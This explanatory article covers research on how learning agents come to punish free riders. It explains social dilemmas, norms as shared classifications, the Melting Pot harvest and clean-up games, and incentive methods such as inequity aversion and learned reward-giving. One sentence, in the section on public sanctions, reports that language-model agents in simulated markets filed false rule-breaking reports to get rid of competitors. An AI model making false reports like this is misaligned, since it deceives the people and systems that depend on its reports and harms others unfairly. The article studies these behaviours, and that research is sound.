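# How artificial agents learn to punish: sanctions and norm classifiers in multi-agent reinforcement learning

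## Learning agents, social norms and the problem of who punishes

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. This world is usually a small video game in which agents move around a grid, gather food and get in one another's way. In some experiments, researchers also give the agents a way to punish one another, then study whether a shared pattern of punishment forms and whether it benefits the group. Much of the thinking behind this work comes from economics and the study of social norms, where researchers have asked for decades why anyone bothers to punish a stranger's bad behaviour.

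### How one agent learns, and how several do

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of short steps. At each step it receives an observation (in these games, usually an image of its surroundings), picks an action from a fixed list, and receives a reward, a number that the designer attaches to events such as eating an apple. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent has observed so far. In current work the policy is a neural network whose choices are close to random at first. Training adjusts the network over many millions of steps, so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable and those that led to less become less probable.

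Agents are trained to maximise their total reward over the long run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37. Discounting matters for punishment because the punisher loses reward at once, while any benefit comes later, through someone else's changed behaviour.

The usual formal model for several agents is a Markov game, and Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) use a version of it in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. All agents act at the same time. The game is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agents' joint action. Each agent has only a partial view of the state. Each also has its own reward function, and one agent's gain need not be another's loss. Each agent trains its own network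 only on its own discounted reward and shares no parameters with the others.

From the position of any one agent, the others are part of the environment. That environment keeps shifting, since they are learning too.

### Free riders, on the work and on the punishing

Agents of this kind run into social dilemmas: situations in which each does better by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all of them make it. The textbook case is the public-goods game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran it with language models as players, but the arithmetic is the same for any player. Seven players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among all seven, whoever paid in:

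payoff = (20 − own contribution) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) / 7

Each token put into the pool grows to 1.6 tokens, which are split equally among the seven players, so the contributor gets back only 0.23. The contributor loses 0.77 whatever the others do, and the other six gain 1.37 between them. If all seven contribute all 20 of their tokens, each ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the six end with 27.4 each and the seventh with 47.4. This is the free-rider problem, in which each agent does better by leaving the shared work to others.

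Punishment can make free riding unprofitable. In the experiment's second stage, each player in a sanctioning group gets another 20 tokens, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target. Suppose all seven players belong to that group. The holdout gained 15.4 tokens by not contributing. If each of the six contributors spends one token on punishment, the holdout loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. But if one of the six saves its token, the holdout loses only 15, and free riding is again more profitable, by a little under half a token. Within the round, each contributor is one token better off not punishing. Over many rounds, punishing may be worthwhile, since a free rider who starts contributing earns each of the others 4.6 tokens a round. A player can count on that gain, though, only if it expects the other five to punish too.

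Punishing violators lowers an agent's own reward, so an agent may comply with a norm but leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) notes, in connection with reinforcement learning, that punishers also risk retaliation and that punishment lowers the combined reward of the population. In the token game, each act of punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the group gains only if later behaviour improves. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who never punish can do better than those who do and gradually displace them, until too few punishers remain and free riders return. Punishment can decline in the same way within a single learning agent's policy as it does across a population, because training makes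 an action rarer if it lowers the agent's reward and brings no reward that the agent can connect with it.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished free riders heavily, even at a cost to themselves and with no material benefit. They punished more heavily the further a free rider fell short of the group's standard. An artificial agent starts with no such inclination, so either punishing must increase its reward in the game or the designer must build in a motive.

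The token game also leaves out what the sociologists Marwell and Oliver call the start-up problem: work brings a return only if enough agents do the same work, so nobody gains by starting alone. In the token game, a contribution returns 0.23 on the token however many others contribute, but in many joint tasks the first contribution returns nothing. In one of the games that Vinitsky and colleagues use, for example, apples fail to grow if the agents divide their cleaning equally between two kinds of pollution, so they have to concentrate on one. The start-up problem tends to arise early in training, when hardly any agents work consistently at anything. Free riding becomes the larger temptation later, once most agents are working and a few can benefit from their work without contributing. Punishing idlers does little for the start-up problem if half the punishers favour one kind of work and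 half the other, so the punishers have to agree on which work to favour.

### A norm as a public classification

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, start from agreement of this sort. They imagine a seller who deals repeatedly with two buyers and can cut corners with either. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to buy for one period. A boycott by one buyer costs the seller too little to deter this behaviour, but a boycott by both is enough. However, each buyer judges privately what counts as a breach of contract, and their judgements differ. A buyer who boycotts over a grievance that the other does not recognise therefore boycotts alone, and bears the cost without deterring the seller.

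In the model, which has no police force, the buyers need a public source that classifies the seller's acts as breaches or non-breaches. Each buyer must also know that the other uses the same source. They will follow it only if they agree with its verdicts often enough to make boycotting worthwhile, including boycotts over wrongs to the other buyer.

A social norm, on this view, is a group's shared classification of behaviour as approved or disapproved, upheld by sanctions. Hadfield and Weingast borrowed the vocabulary from machine learning, in which a classifier is a function that assigns data to categories, as a spam filter does with e-mail. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute develops the same theory. Unlike most theories of norms, which focus on how to get agents to comply, this one focuses on how to get them to punish, and to punish the same things. Once a group manages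 that, compliance follows, because self-interested agents avoid whatever reliably brings punishment. The essay also distinguishes third-party punishment, which follows the shared classification, from retaliation, in which an agent acts on its own judgement that it has been wronged.

The classification view doesn't require a norm to do any good, so it can include harmful or inefficient norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the many norms of this kind count against attempts to explain norms purely by the functions they serve. The classification view also covers silly rules, which are enforced even though their content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Some philosophers instead explain norms mainly through expectations. In Cristina Bicchieri's account, people conform on condition that they expect others to conform and to think conformity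 right. This approach may well be closer to human life. But the classification view is more practical for experiments with game-playing agents, because a researcher can record who punished whom, and after what behaviour, without establishing what any agent believes.

A sharper objection comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. Leibo also co-wrote the paper with Vinitsky, so this is partly a dispute within one research programme. Both papers tie norms to patterns of sanctioning, but Leibo and colleagues deny that sanctions work chiefly by lowering the offender's payoff. For example, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately shapes the friend's idea of what prime ministers may do, even though the prime minister never hears of it and so is not punished. They also object that in reward-based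 models the modeller must choose the size of every payoff, and that small changes can reverse the result. This is true of the token game. If a punishment token took 2 from its target instead of 3, all six contributors could spend one each and free riding would still earn more than contributing.

Vinitsky and colleagues define a sanctioning opportunity as a moment when one agent can punish another, which in their games means having the other within range of a short zapping beam. Firing the beam counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. The definition covers only events that everyone in the game recognises as sanctions, so it excludes many harmful acts. They give the example of a car horn, which drivers use both to admonish and to warn, so a driver who is only being warned may still feel rebuked.

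The beam has the same ambiguity, and this is the definition's weakest point. If an agent zaps a rival to reach a berry first, the zap still counts as disapproval. If an agent ignores an offender beside it because it is busy eating, that counts as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues themselves suggest that the earliest pattern in a group may be as crude as zapping whoever might compete for a visible berry, so a norm in these experiments can begin as self-interested competition for food.

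### What an agent has to learn

Living under such a norm can involve learning to tell what the group disapproves of, learning to punish it, and learning to avoid punishment. An agent can easily have one of these abilities without the others. It can learn to avoid punishment from its own reward alone, because after being zapped enough times for one kind of behaviour, it stops, without needing to learn what the group condemns in general. It may then comply perfectly and never punish anyone, which makes it a second-order free rider. Another agent might predict the group's disapproval without error but never use the prediction. Punishing is also a separate skill, since the agent must notice the offender, get within range and aim, using time it could spend eating. The Classifier Norm Model, an agent built by Vinitsky and colleagues, has a separate network for predicting disapproval and an internal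 reward for punishing in line with the prediction.

Recent tests suggest that even large language models find it hard to work out what a group disapproves of. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated community that enforces a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as an odd way of queueing. The newcomer can still make a forbidden move, but doing so brings a public sanction, and each sanction subtracts a fixed penalty from its task reward. It has 200 steps to work out the norm before the test begins. The best of seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned but learned little from watching others.

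In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in a debate setting, where a group of agents refuses to share its reasoning with a newcomer that breaks a hidden norm of style. When the group's members also had harmless quirks, the newcomer copied the quirks along with the norm, even when it was explicitly penalized for doing so. Both experiments concern reading a norm and complying with it. The newcomer in *NormGym* can only move in four directions or wait, so it cannot punish anybody. The reinforcement-learning experiments also cover enforcement.

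### Why make sanctions public

An agent that observes only part of its environment encounters few sanctions, so it has little evidence of how the group classifies behaviour. Many methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning avoid such limits by sharing information or rewards among agents. Some train all the agents together, often with a central network that evaluates their joint behaviour, and the agents act separately only once deployed. Others let agents read one another's policies while they learn, see one another's rewards, or transfer reward to one another. According to Vinitsky and colleagues, most methods that learn without a separate training phase and still reliably find good outcomes in collective problems need public or transferable rewards.

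Requiring agents to share their reward functions can be impractical outside a laboratory. Self-driving cars from rival companies share the road, and a company may regard its reward function as proprietary. If engineers built the function from users' data, privacy rules may forbid them to publish it. A company may also want to change its reward function without disrupting other companies' cars. Human drivers cannot broadcast a reward signal, but they can honk or leave a one-star review, so people and machines could use the same channel for sanctions.

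Vinitsky and colleagues therefore make sanctions public but keep policies and rewards private. Every agent can learn from every sanction in the group, including those it did not witness. The scheme resembles gossip in a village, or a database that all cars read and write, from which a car new to a city might learn the local driving customs. Each entry records who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it punished. For a car with cameras, sharing what it saw is a real disclosure, so the privacy argument holds better for rewards than for observations. The scheme also assumes that everyone agrees on which events are sanctions, which is a strong assumption for signals such as a car horn.

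Higher rewards during training would show that punishment can help a group of this kind, but not whether the punishment would last, work in new settings, or be open to misuse. Where punishment works, offences stop, so agents no longer see the examples that taught them what to punish, and they may stop punishing. Agents that have only trained with one another may have learned just their partners' habits or the layout of one map, which would not help them among strangers or under a different rule. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found misuse in simulated markets where language-model agents could report one another for breaking rules. Badly behaved agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

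## The harvest and clean-up games and what a zap does in them

Many of the experiments on learned punishment use games from Melting Pot, an open-source suite that DeepMind introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games, with more than 250 tests in which trained agents meet unfamiliar partners. In most of the games, an agent sees an 11-by-11 window of squares that extends nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side, so it can easily miss someone coming up from behind.

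The four relevant games are Commons Harvest, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and Clean Up with Startup Problem. Agents in all four have a zapping beam, but the effect of a hit differs between games and sometimes between versions of the same game.

### Commons Harvest

In Commons Harvest, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. An eaten apple may grow back, with a chance that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the empty spot. With three or more nearby, the chance is 0.025 per step (an average wait of 40 steps). With two it is 0.005 (200 steps), with one it is 0.001 (1,000 steps), and with none it is zero. Once agents have eaten a whole patch, it stays bare for the rest of the episode.

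In the harvest game, everyone has to cooperate by leaving some apples uneaten. A free rider strips a patch that others have been sparing. An agent alone on the map has no reason to take a patch's last apple until near the end of the episode, but an agent with neighbours may take it sooner because one of them could get it first.

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game to run faster and mixed agents trained on a shared reward with selfish agents trained only on their own reward. On an open map, one selfish agent severely cut the others' rewards. It took more than one to do this on a map with two walled rooms, because an agent that had stripped the first room still had to find the entrance to the second.

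### Twelve agents with a time-out beam

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied an earlier version of this game, with faster regrowth. Twelve agents, each with its own small network, learned independently over thousands of episodes of 1,000 steps. The game was modelled on a laboratory game for human players, in which a player could pay a fee to fine someone else. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with a "time-out beam" that removes its target from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the target misses the chance to eat, and the agent that fires loses a little time chasing and aiming.

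Individual rewards reveal little about the state of a group like this, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

- **Efficiency:** the group's total reward, divided by the length of the episode.
- **Equality:** 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards, so that 1 means everyone earned the same.
- **Sustainability:** the average step at which agents collected their apples. A late average means the apples lasted.
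- **Peace:** the average number of agents not in time-out.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered around eating whatever apples they came across. They got no benefit from the beam and soon stopped using it. Then they became so good at finding apples that they depleted the supply. At the worst point, they stripped the map about halfway through each episode and collected fewer than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they were moving at random.

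The recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents learned that zapping a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began zapping when apples were plentiful too. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. In a comparison run without the beam, agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

Agents in time-out don't eat, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. Removing a careful harvester has the same effect as removing a greedy one, so this result doesn't require the group to have learned to punish overharvesting. None of the four measures records what the target was doing when it was hit, so they cannot show whether agents aimed at greedy harvesters.

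Two further experiments suggest that the agents compete for territory. In one, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It used the beam to keep the others out of one part of the map, where it harvested sustainably. The other eleven generally exhausted the apples elsewhere and earned less. In the other experiment, all twelve had the beam, but walls divided the map into regions. Where a region had a single entrance, rewards became much less equal, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was also more fertile, the other agents never caught up.

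Late in training, an agent that zapped earned more than one that did not, whatever the others did. The stable outcome was therefore for all twelve to zap, although the group earned most when five zapped and seven did not. Under Vinitsky and colleagues' definition, all of these zaps would count as disapproval, so the number of zaps is weak evidence of a norm. Better evidence would be that agents who behave one way are zapped more often than agents who behave another way in otherwise similar situations.

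### Clean Up

In Clean Up, seven agents share a map with an apple orchard and a river. Each apple is again worth 1. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and beyond a certain level apples stop growing. Agents must clean the river to keep apples growing, but cleaning earns no reward itself, and they can do it only close to the pollution, away from the orchard. A free rider stays in the orchard and eats the apples that grow because other agents clean.

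A few cleaners are enough to keep the apples growing. Agapiou and colleagues report that apples grow fastest when two agents clean at once. In Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up, apples grew only when the group had at least three cooperative agents.

Selfish learners do very badly at this game. When Guo and colleagues rewarded agents only for their own apples, the mean return was 0. When agents passed on part of their rewards, so that another agent's apple was worth half as much to an agent as its own, the mean return rose to about 1,780. The agents can therefore learn to clean if they have a reason to. Pooling all rewards equally gave only about 970, perhaps because an agent that receives the same reward whatever it does has trouble learning which of its actions helped.

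In Melting Pot's version, a zap removes its target for 50 steps, twice as long as in the experiment by Perolat and colleagues. The beam alone does not solve the free-rider problem. In the baseline runs by Agapiou and colleagues, only agents trained on the group's average reward did significantly better than random play. The layout may be part of the difficulty, because the beam is too short to reach idlers in the orchard from the river. An agent at the river has to stop cleaning and walk back before it can punish them. Other free riders are best placed to punish them because they are already in the orchard.

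### Allelopathic Harvest

Allelopathic Harvest has red, green and blue berries. It is named after plants that suppress their neighbours' growth, because each colour holds back the other two. Vinitsky and colleagues ran it with 16 agents on a map that wraps around at the edges and has 384 berry sites. An agent can fire a planting beam to change a site's colour. At each step, an empty site of a given colour produces a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 × c, where c is the number of sites of that colour.

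If all c sites of one colour are empty and ready to grow, they yield 0.0000025 × c² berries a step between them. For a map with a single colour (a monoculture), that gives

0.0000025 × 384² ≈ 0.37 berries a step

and for an equal three-way split

3 × 0.0000025 × 128² ≈ 0.12 berries a step.

A monoculture is therefore three times as productive as the evenly split map. If the agents share the berries equally, each gets one about every 43 steps instead of every 130. Both rates are upper limits, because a site with an uneaten berry produces nothing more and berries cannot grow under an agent. A site also can't regrow a berry for 10 steps after an agent eats one, but this hardly matters because regrowth takes over 1,000 steps on average even in a monoculture.

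The agents don't all benefit from the same colour winning. Each earns 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. The favourite is red for eight agents and green for the other eight, and no agent favours blue. The table gives the resulting rewards, assuming that both halves of the group eat the same number of berries and that agents eat their favourite colour where they can.

| Colours on the map | Berries per step | Reward per step, the eight who prefer red | Reward per step, the eight who prefer green |
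|---|---|---|---|
| All red | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| All green | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| All blue | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Half red, half green | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| One third each | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Any monoculture, even a blue one, is better for every agent than the even split at the start of the game. But agents that prefer green gain nothing if red takes over a map that is already half red and half green, because they would eat twice as many berries, each worth half as much to them. The agents can therefore get stuck at that point, although switching the whole map to either color would raise their total reward by 50%.

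Planting is the shared work, and at first it adds very little to the harvest. By the same arithmetic, if an agent changes one site from a colour with *a* sites to a colour with *b* sites, the group's yield rises by 0.000005 × (*b* − *a* + 1) berries a step. On an evenly split map that is 0.000005, or one extra berry for the whole group every 200,000 steps. Changing the last site to complete a monoculture adds 383 times as much. The start-up problem is that planting adds almost nothing until many others have planted the same colour. The free-rider problem remains throughout, because even the last change brings the group only about two extra berries over the next 1,000 steps, shared among 16 agents. A planter would usually do better to look for berries to eat.

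### Colour as a record of work

An agent in this game takes on the colour of the berry it last planted. When it eats a berry, it turns grey with a probability of 1 minus the dominant colour's share of the sites, which is two thirds when the three colours are evenly split. A grey agent has therefore eaten since it last planted and is probably a free rider, while a blue agent among red berries has probably been working against the majority. Other agents can infer this from its colour even if they did not see it plant or eat.

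In earlier runs, when one colour dominated, there was little left to plant, so even willing workers turned grey and looked like free riders. The agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid this. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore made the chance of turning grey depend on the state of the map. This stopped the rapid recolouring but made an agent's colour a less reliable record of what it had done. When one colour covers 90% of the sites, a coloured agent can eat ten berries on average before it turns grey, so a free rider can pass for a worker for some time.

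The colours also make the task easier than most real cases of norm enforcement, because the game reduces an agent's recent history to a single visible sign of the behaviour the group needs to agree on. Commons Harvest has no such sign for an agent that has just eaten the last apple of a patch.

### What two zaps cost

In Allelopathic Harvest, the zapping beam covers the three-by-three area of squares in front of the agent. Firing takes up the whole step, so the agent cannot also move. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. The mark fades if the target goes 50 steps without another hit. A second hit within that time costs the target 10 points and removes it from the game for 25 steps, during which it sees only a black screen. The mark shows that an agent was zapped recently, whether or not it deserved it, whereas in a related berry game with a poisonous berry, the mark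 shows that an agent has broken a rule.

The first hit is mild because an agent that stands still for 25 steps loses only a little over half a berry on average, even in a monoculture. The second is severe because it takes away 10 points. An agent needs about 220 steps of eating to earn that many if its favourite colour covers the map, about 430 if another colour does, and nearly 800 if the map is evenly split.

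An agent that fires the beam loses only time. A few steps of aiming can take 10 points from another agent, whereas a punisher in the token game gave up one token to take away three. Second-order free riding is therefore less tempting here, but still tempting, because an agent isn't eating while it looks for offenders. Because firing takes so little time, the beam is also attractive as a weapon against competitors for food.

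The heavy penalty takes two hits in quick succession, so it falls mostly on agents that several others are inclined to zap or that one persistent attacker follows. If punishers disagree about what deserves a zap, their targets will more often receive only a short freeze. The boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's model likewise works only if both buyers join in.

### Clean Up with Startup Problem

Vinitsky and colleagues adapted their second game from Clean Up. The river has two kinds of pollution, one on each side of a divide, and the zap works as it does in Allelopathic Harvest. Agents earn 1 for each apple. According to the paper, apples grow faster the more one kind of pollution outweighs the other, and none grow if agents clean both kinds equally. The shared work is therefore to clean the same kind of pollution as everyone else, and agents can fail at it by staying in the orchard or by cleaning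 the wrong side.

An agent's colour again shows whether it has worked recently. The agent takes on the colour of the pollution it last cleaned, keeps it while eating the next 20 apples, and turns grey on the 21st. Workers can therefore eat plenty between cleanings without turning grey, but a free rider can also pass as a worker for 20 apples after one successful shot of the cleaning beam.

The formula printed for apple growth does not match this description. It is equivalent to 0.05 × (1 − 0.25 × (pq)¹⁰), where p and q are the two kinds' shares of the remaining pollution. Since p and q add up to 1, pq is at most 0.25, and 0.25¹⁰ is about one in a million. The growth rate would therefore be almost exactly 0.05 whatever the agents cleaned, and they would have no reason to clean. A misplaced factor is a likely explanation. If pq were instead divided by 0.25 before being raised to the tenth power,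 growth would be zero for equal shares and 0.05 when only one kind of pollution was left, as described. For rebuilding the game, the description is more reliable than the printed formula, and the original code would be better still.

### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Melting Pot's own versions. For example, *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on Melting Pot's seven-player Clean Up, and a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses two walled variants of Commons Harvest. Others reuse parts of the games in their own designs. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, combined apples, a polluted river and marked territories in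 one game.

The rules have also changed between versions. Melting Pot 2.0's Allelopathic Harvest has 348 plants instead of 384 sites, and each plant's growth chance is 0.000005 times the number of plants of the same colour, twice the rate that Vinitsky and colleagues give. In this version, a monoculture yields up to about 0.61 berries a step and an even split about 0.20. The ratio is still three to one, so the dilemma is the same, but researchers cannot directly compare scores from the two versions.

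Computing time used to be the main obstacle for newcomers. The SocialJax suite reduces it by running thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. With 4,096 copies of Clean Up, it runs about 610,000 steps a second, compared with 2,700 for a single copy of the original, and Guo and colleagues report that training is 50 to 140 times faster. The suite's nine games include Clean Up and three variants of Commons Harvest, but not Allelopathic Harvest, the berry game in which Vinitsky and colleagues tested their agents.

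The newest versions are for language models. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has teams of five models play OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest. The players don't know the map or some of the rules, which change from episode to episode, but a team gets five attempts under the same rules in each episode. In OpenHarvest, a zap sends its target back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps, but does not take away points. OpenCleanup gives players a beam for cleaning but no zap to use on one another, so researchers can use it to study free riding but not this kind of punishment.

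Both old problems reappeared. In OpenCleanup, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning over the five attempts in nearly every team. In OpenHarvest, every team ran out of apples in every attempt, although all of them could zap. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 made the apples last much longer than the others, but their agents largely stopped holding back from the third attempt on. One noted, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

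## Where an agent's motive to punish comes from

In the harvest experiment by Perolat and colleagues, agents kept zapping because each zap left more apples for the agent that fired. Punishing a free rider usually brings the punisher no such benefit, so an agent that learns only from its own reward tends to stop punishing. Researchers have therefore changed what the punisher gains. Their methods differ in how well they target punishment and in how much each agent must know about the others.

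### Envy and guilt

Many people will give up money to make an outcome more equal. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built this preference into learning agents, using a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. At each step, agent *i* learns from an adjusted reward *u* instead of its game reward *r*:

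uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the others. Each *e* is a smoothed total of an agent's recent rewards. At every step it becomes γλe + r, where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. Without smoothing, an agent would seem to fall behind whenever a neighbour happened to eat first.

The α term lowers an agent's reward when the agent has earned less than others, and the β term lowers it when the agent has earned more. Hughes and colleagues compare α to envy and β to guilt. Both terms are pseudorewards, which motivate an agent but don't count toward its score.

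Envy can make punishment worthwhile immediately. In this version of the games, each of five agents has a beam that takes 1 point from the user and, if it hits, 50 from the target. Suppose one agent has a smoothed total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. With α at 5, the value that worked best, each of the four has an envy penalty of 5/4 × 8 = 10 points at that step. If one of them hits the leader with the beam, the leader drops to −40 and no longer causes envy. The punisher loses 1 point by firing and falls 1 point behind the other three, which adds an envy penalty of 3.75. Its total loss is 4.75 instead of 10.

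In the harvest game, a single envious agent among the five was enough to keep the apples growing, because its fines reached greedy agents just as they were overeating. Envy did not help in Clean Up, because a fine makes idling in the orchard less profitable but doesn't make cleaning the river any more attractive. Guilt worked better there. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently, since cleaning gave the others more to eat and narrowed the gap. Guilt brought only a small improvement in the harvest game, where its signal depended on a quickly changing pattern of apples. In both games, the benefit of the pseudoreward disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed it.

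An envious agent punishes a neighbour for having more, however the neighbour got it. Hughes and colleagues tested this by putting two agents in separate rooms and giving one twice as many apples to start with. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the other had not yet eaten. It gained nothing by pressing the button, and a purely selfish agent didn't press it. Envious agents did, even though the richer agent had broken no rule. In the harvest game, the richest agent is often the greediest, so envious agents often end up punishing the right one.

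Guilty agents have a different weakness. Selfish agents can exploit them, so guilt works only if most of the group has it.

Envy is also wasteful. Each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and the group in the harvest game lost much of what it gained. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid fines that don't work. An agent divides the past into equal periods and checks whether its partner defected less often in each one than in the one before. It then punishes a new defection with the probability

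1 − (periods without improvement) / (all past periods)

and makes the punishment heavier for worse defections. If the partner failed to improve in two of four periods, the probability is one half. By the same formula, a partner that never improves eventually goes unpunished, so the rule saves effort by giving up on the most stubborn free riders.

### Learning what a sanction does to others

Envy makes punishing rewarding in itself. Another approach is to calculate how a sanction will change what others learn. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), an outside planner did this, anticipating the agents' next learning steps to decide how to distribute rewards and punishments. In some simple games, the agents kept cooperating after the planner was switched off. In others, they still needed incentives, though smaller ones over time.

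In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), the agents themselves set incentives for one another. Each agent has a second neural network that takes the others' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of them. These rewards can't be negative, so the agents can't punish, but the same calculation could in principle also be used to set penalties.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-player version of a game called Escape Room. One agent can pull a lever and lose 1 point, which lets the other leave through a door and earn 10. If the second agent gave the first 2 points for pulling the lever, both would be better off. But the gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually over several episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards that arrive later in the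 same episode, so the giver learns only that giving points away lowers its own reward.

The solution is a two-level update, in which the payer learns from the effect of the recipient's learning:

1. All agents play an episode. Each recipient's total reward is its game reward plus the payments it receives.
2. Each recipient *j* adjusts its policy to increase that total. If θⱼ stands for the weights of its policy network, the new weights are θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + k × (the estimated gradient of its total reward), where k is the size of the learning step.
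3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer *i* adjusts ηᵢ, the weights of its payment network, to increase its own game reward in the second episode, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first.

To make the last adjustment, the payer needs to know how its payments affected its later game reward, Jᵢ. The chain rule of calculus gives the answer:

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) × (∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ)

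The first factor is how a change in payment affects the recipient's learning step. The second is how the recipient's new policy affects the payer's reward.

A simplified Escape Room shows both factors. Suppose agent B pulls the lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and agent A always walks to the door and pays B an amount w for pulling. B's learning step changes θ by k × p(1 − p) × (w − 1), so each extra unit of payment adds k × p(1 − p) to θ. A earns 10 if the door opens and loses 1 if it doesn't, so each unit of θ is worth 11 × p(1 − p) to A. For small learning steps, the product of the two factors is about 11k × [p(1 − p)]².

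This effect is positive even when w is too small to make pulling the lever worthwhile, so A can learn to raise a payment that doesn't yet work. However, the effect almost vanishes once B pulls reliably. At p = 0.99 it is about 640 times smaller than at p = 0.5, while A still pays for every pull. The charge for payments then pushes w down, although B may still need the payment to keep pulling.

In the full Escape Room, groups of these agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 points for two players and 8 for three. Ordinary learners given an extra "give reward" action sometimes solved the game too, but their results varied widely between runs. In two-player Clean Up, one agent learned to clean while the other ate almost all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards.

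After 40,000 episodes, though, the harvester also rewarded its partner for cleaning shots that missed the waste. Earlier, it had rewarded successful shots much more than misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that it forgot the difference because its partner had stopped missing. In Escape Room, the agents continued to give correct rewards, apparently because they kept trying random actions often enough for the rewards to matter.

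This motive can also lead an agent to exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired a reward-giving agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the reward-giving agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The pair's total reward was about −3, compared with −2 for two reward-giving agents, which both cooperated.

The standard version of the method needs a lot of information, because each agent that rewards others uses their actual policy weights and learning steps. A decentralised version estimates those weights from behaviour. It still needs each agent's observations, actions and rewards, and it assumes that the others learn by reinforcement. It also solved Escape Room, but more slowly.

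### Fines that go to the punisher

Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, dropped this calculation and let punishers keep the fine. At each step, the game pairs agents at random. Each agent cooperates or defects, and can also name one of those two actions as punishable. If its partner has just taken that action, the partner pays it a fixed fine F:

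punisher's reward = r + F

target's reward = r − F

The fine transfers reward from one agent to another without reducing the total. Each agent is an independent Q-learner, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In the larger games, it sees only the share of agents that cooperated at the previous step. It doesn't need to know which agents cooperated, what they earned or how they learn.

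In public-goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, cooperation rose above 90% with fines but stayed low and unstable without them. In a separate test with 16 agents, those that could fine others earned more late in training than those that could not, regardless of how many of each there were, so leaving punishment to others (second-order free riding) gave agents no advantage.

The size of the fines is hard to judge from the paper. The printed payoff formula gives 128 cooperating agents a total of 128 points per step, but the plotted totals reach about 16,000. The experiments may have used payoffs multiplied by the number of agents. If so, the 160-point fine in the 64-agent game was about two and a half times the cost of cooperating.

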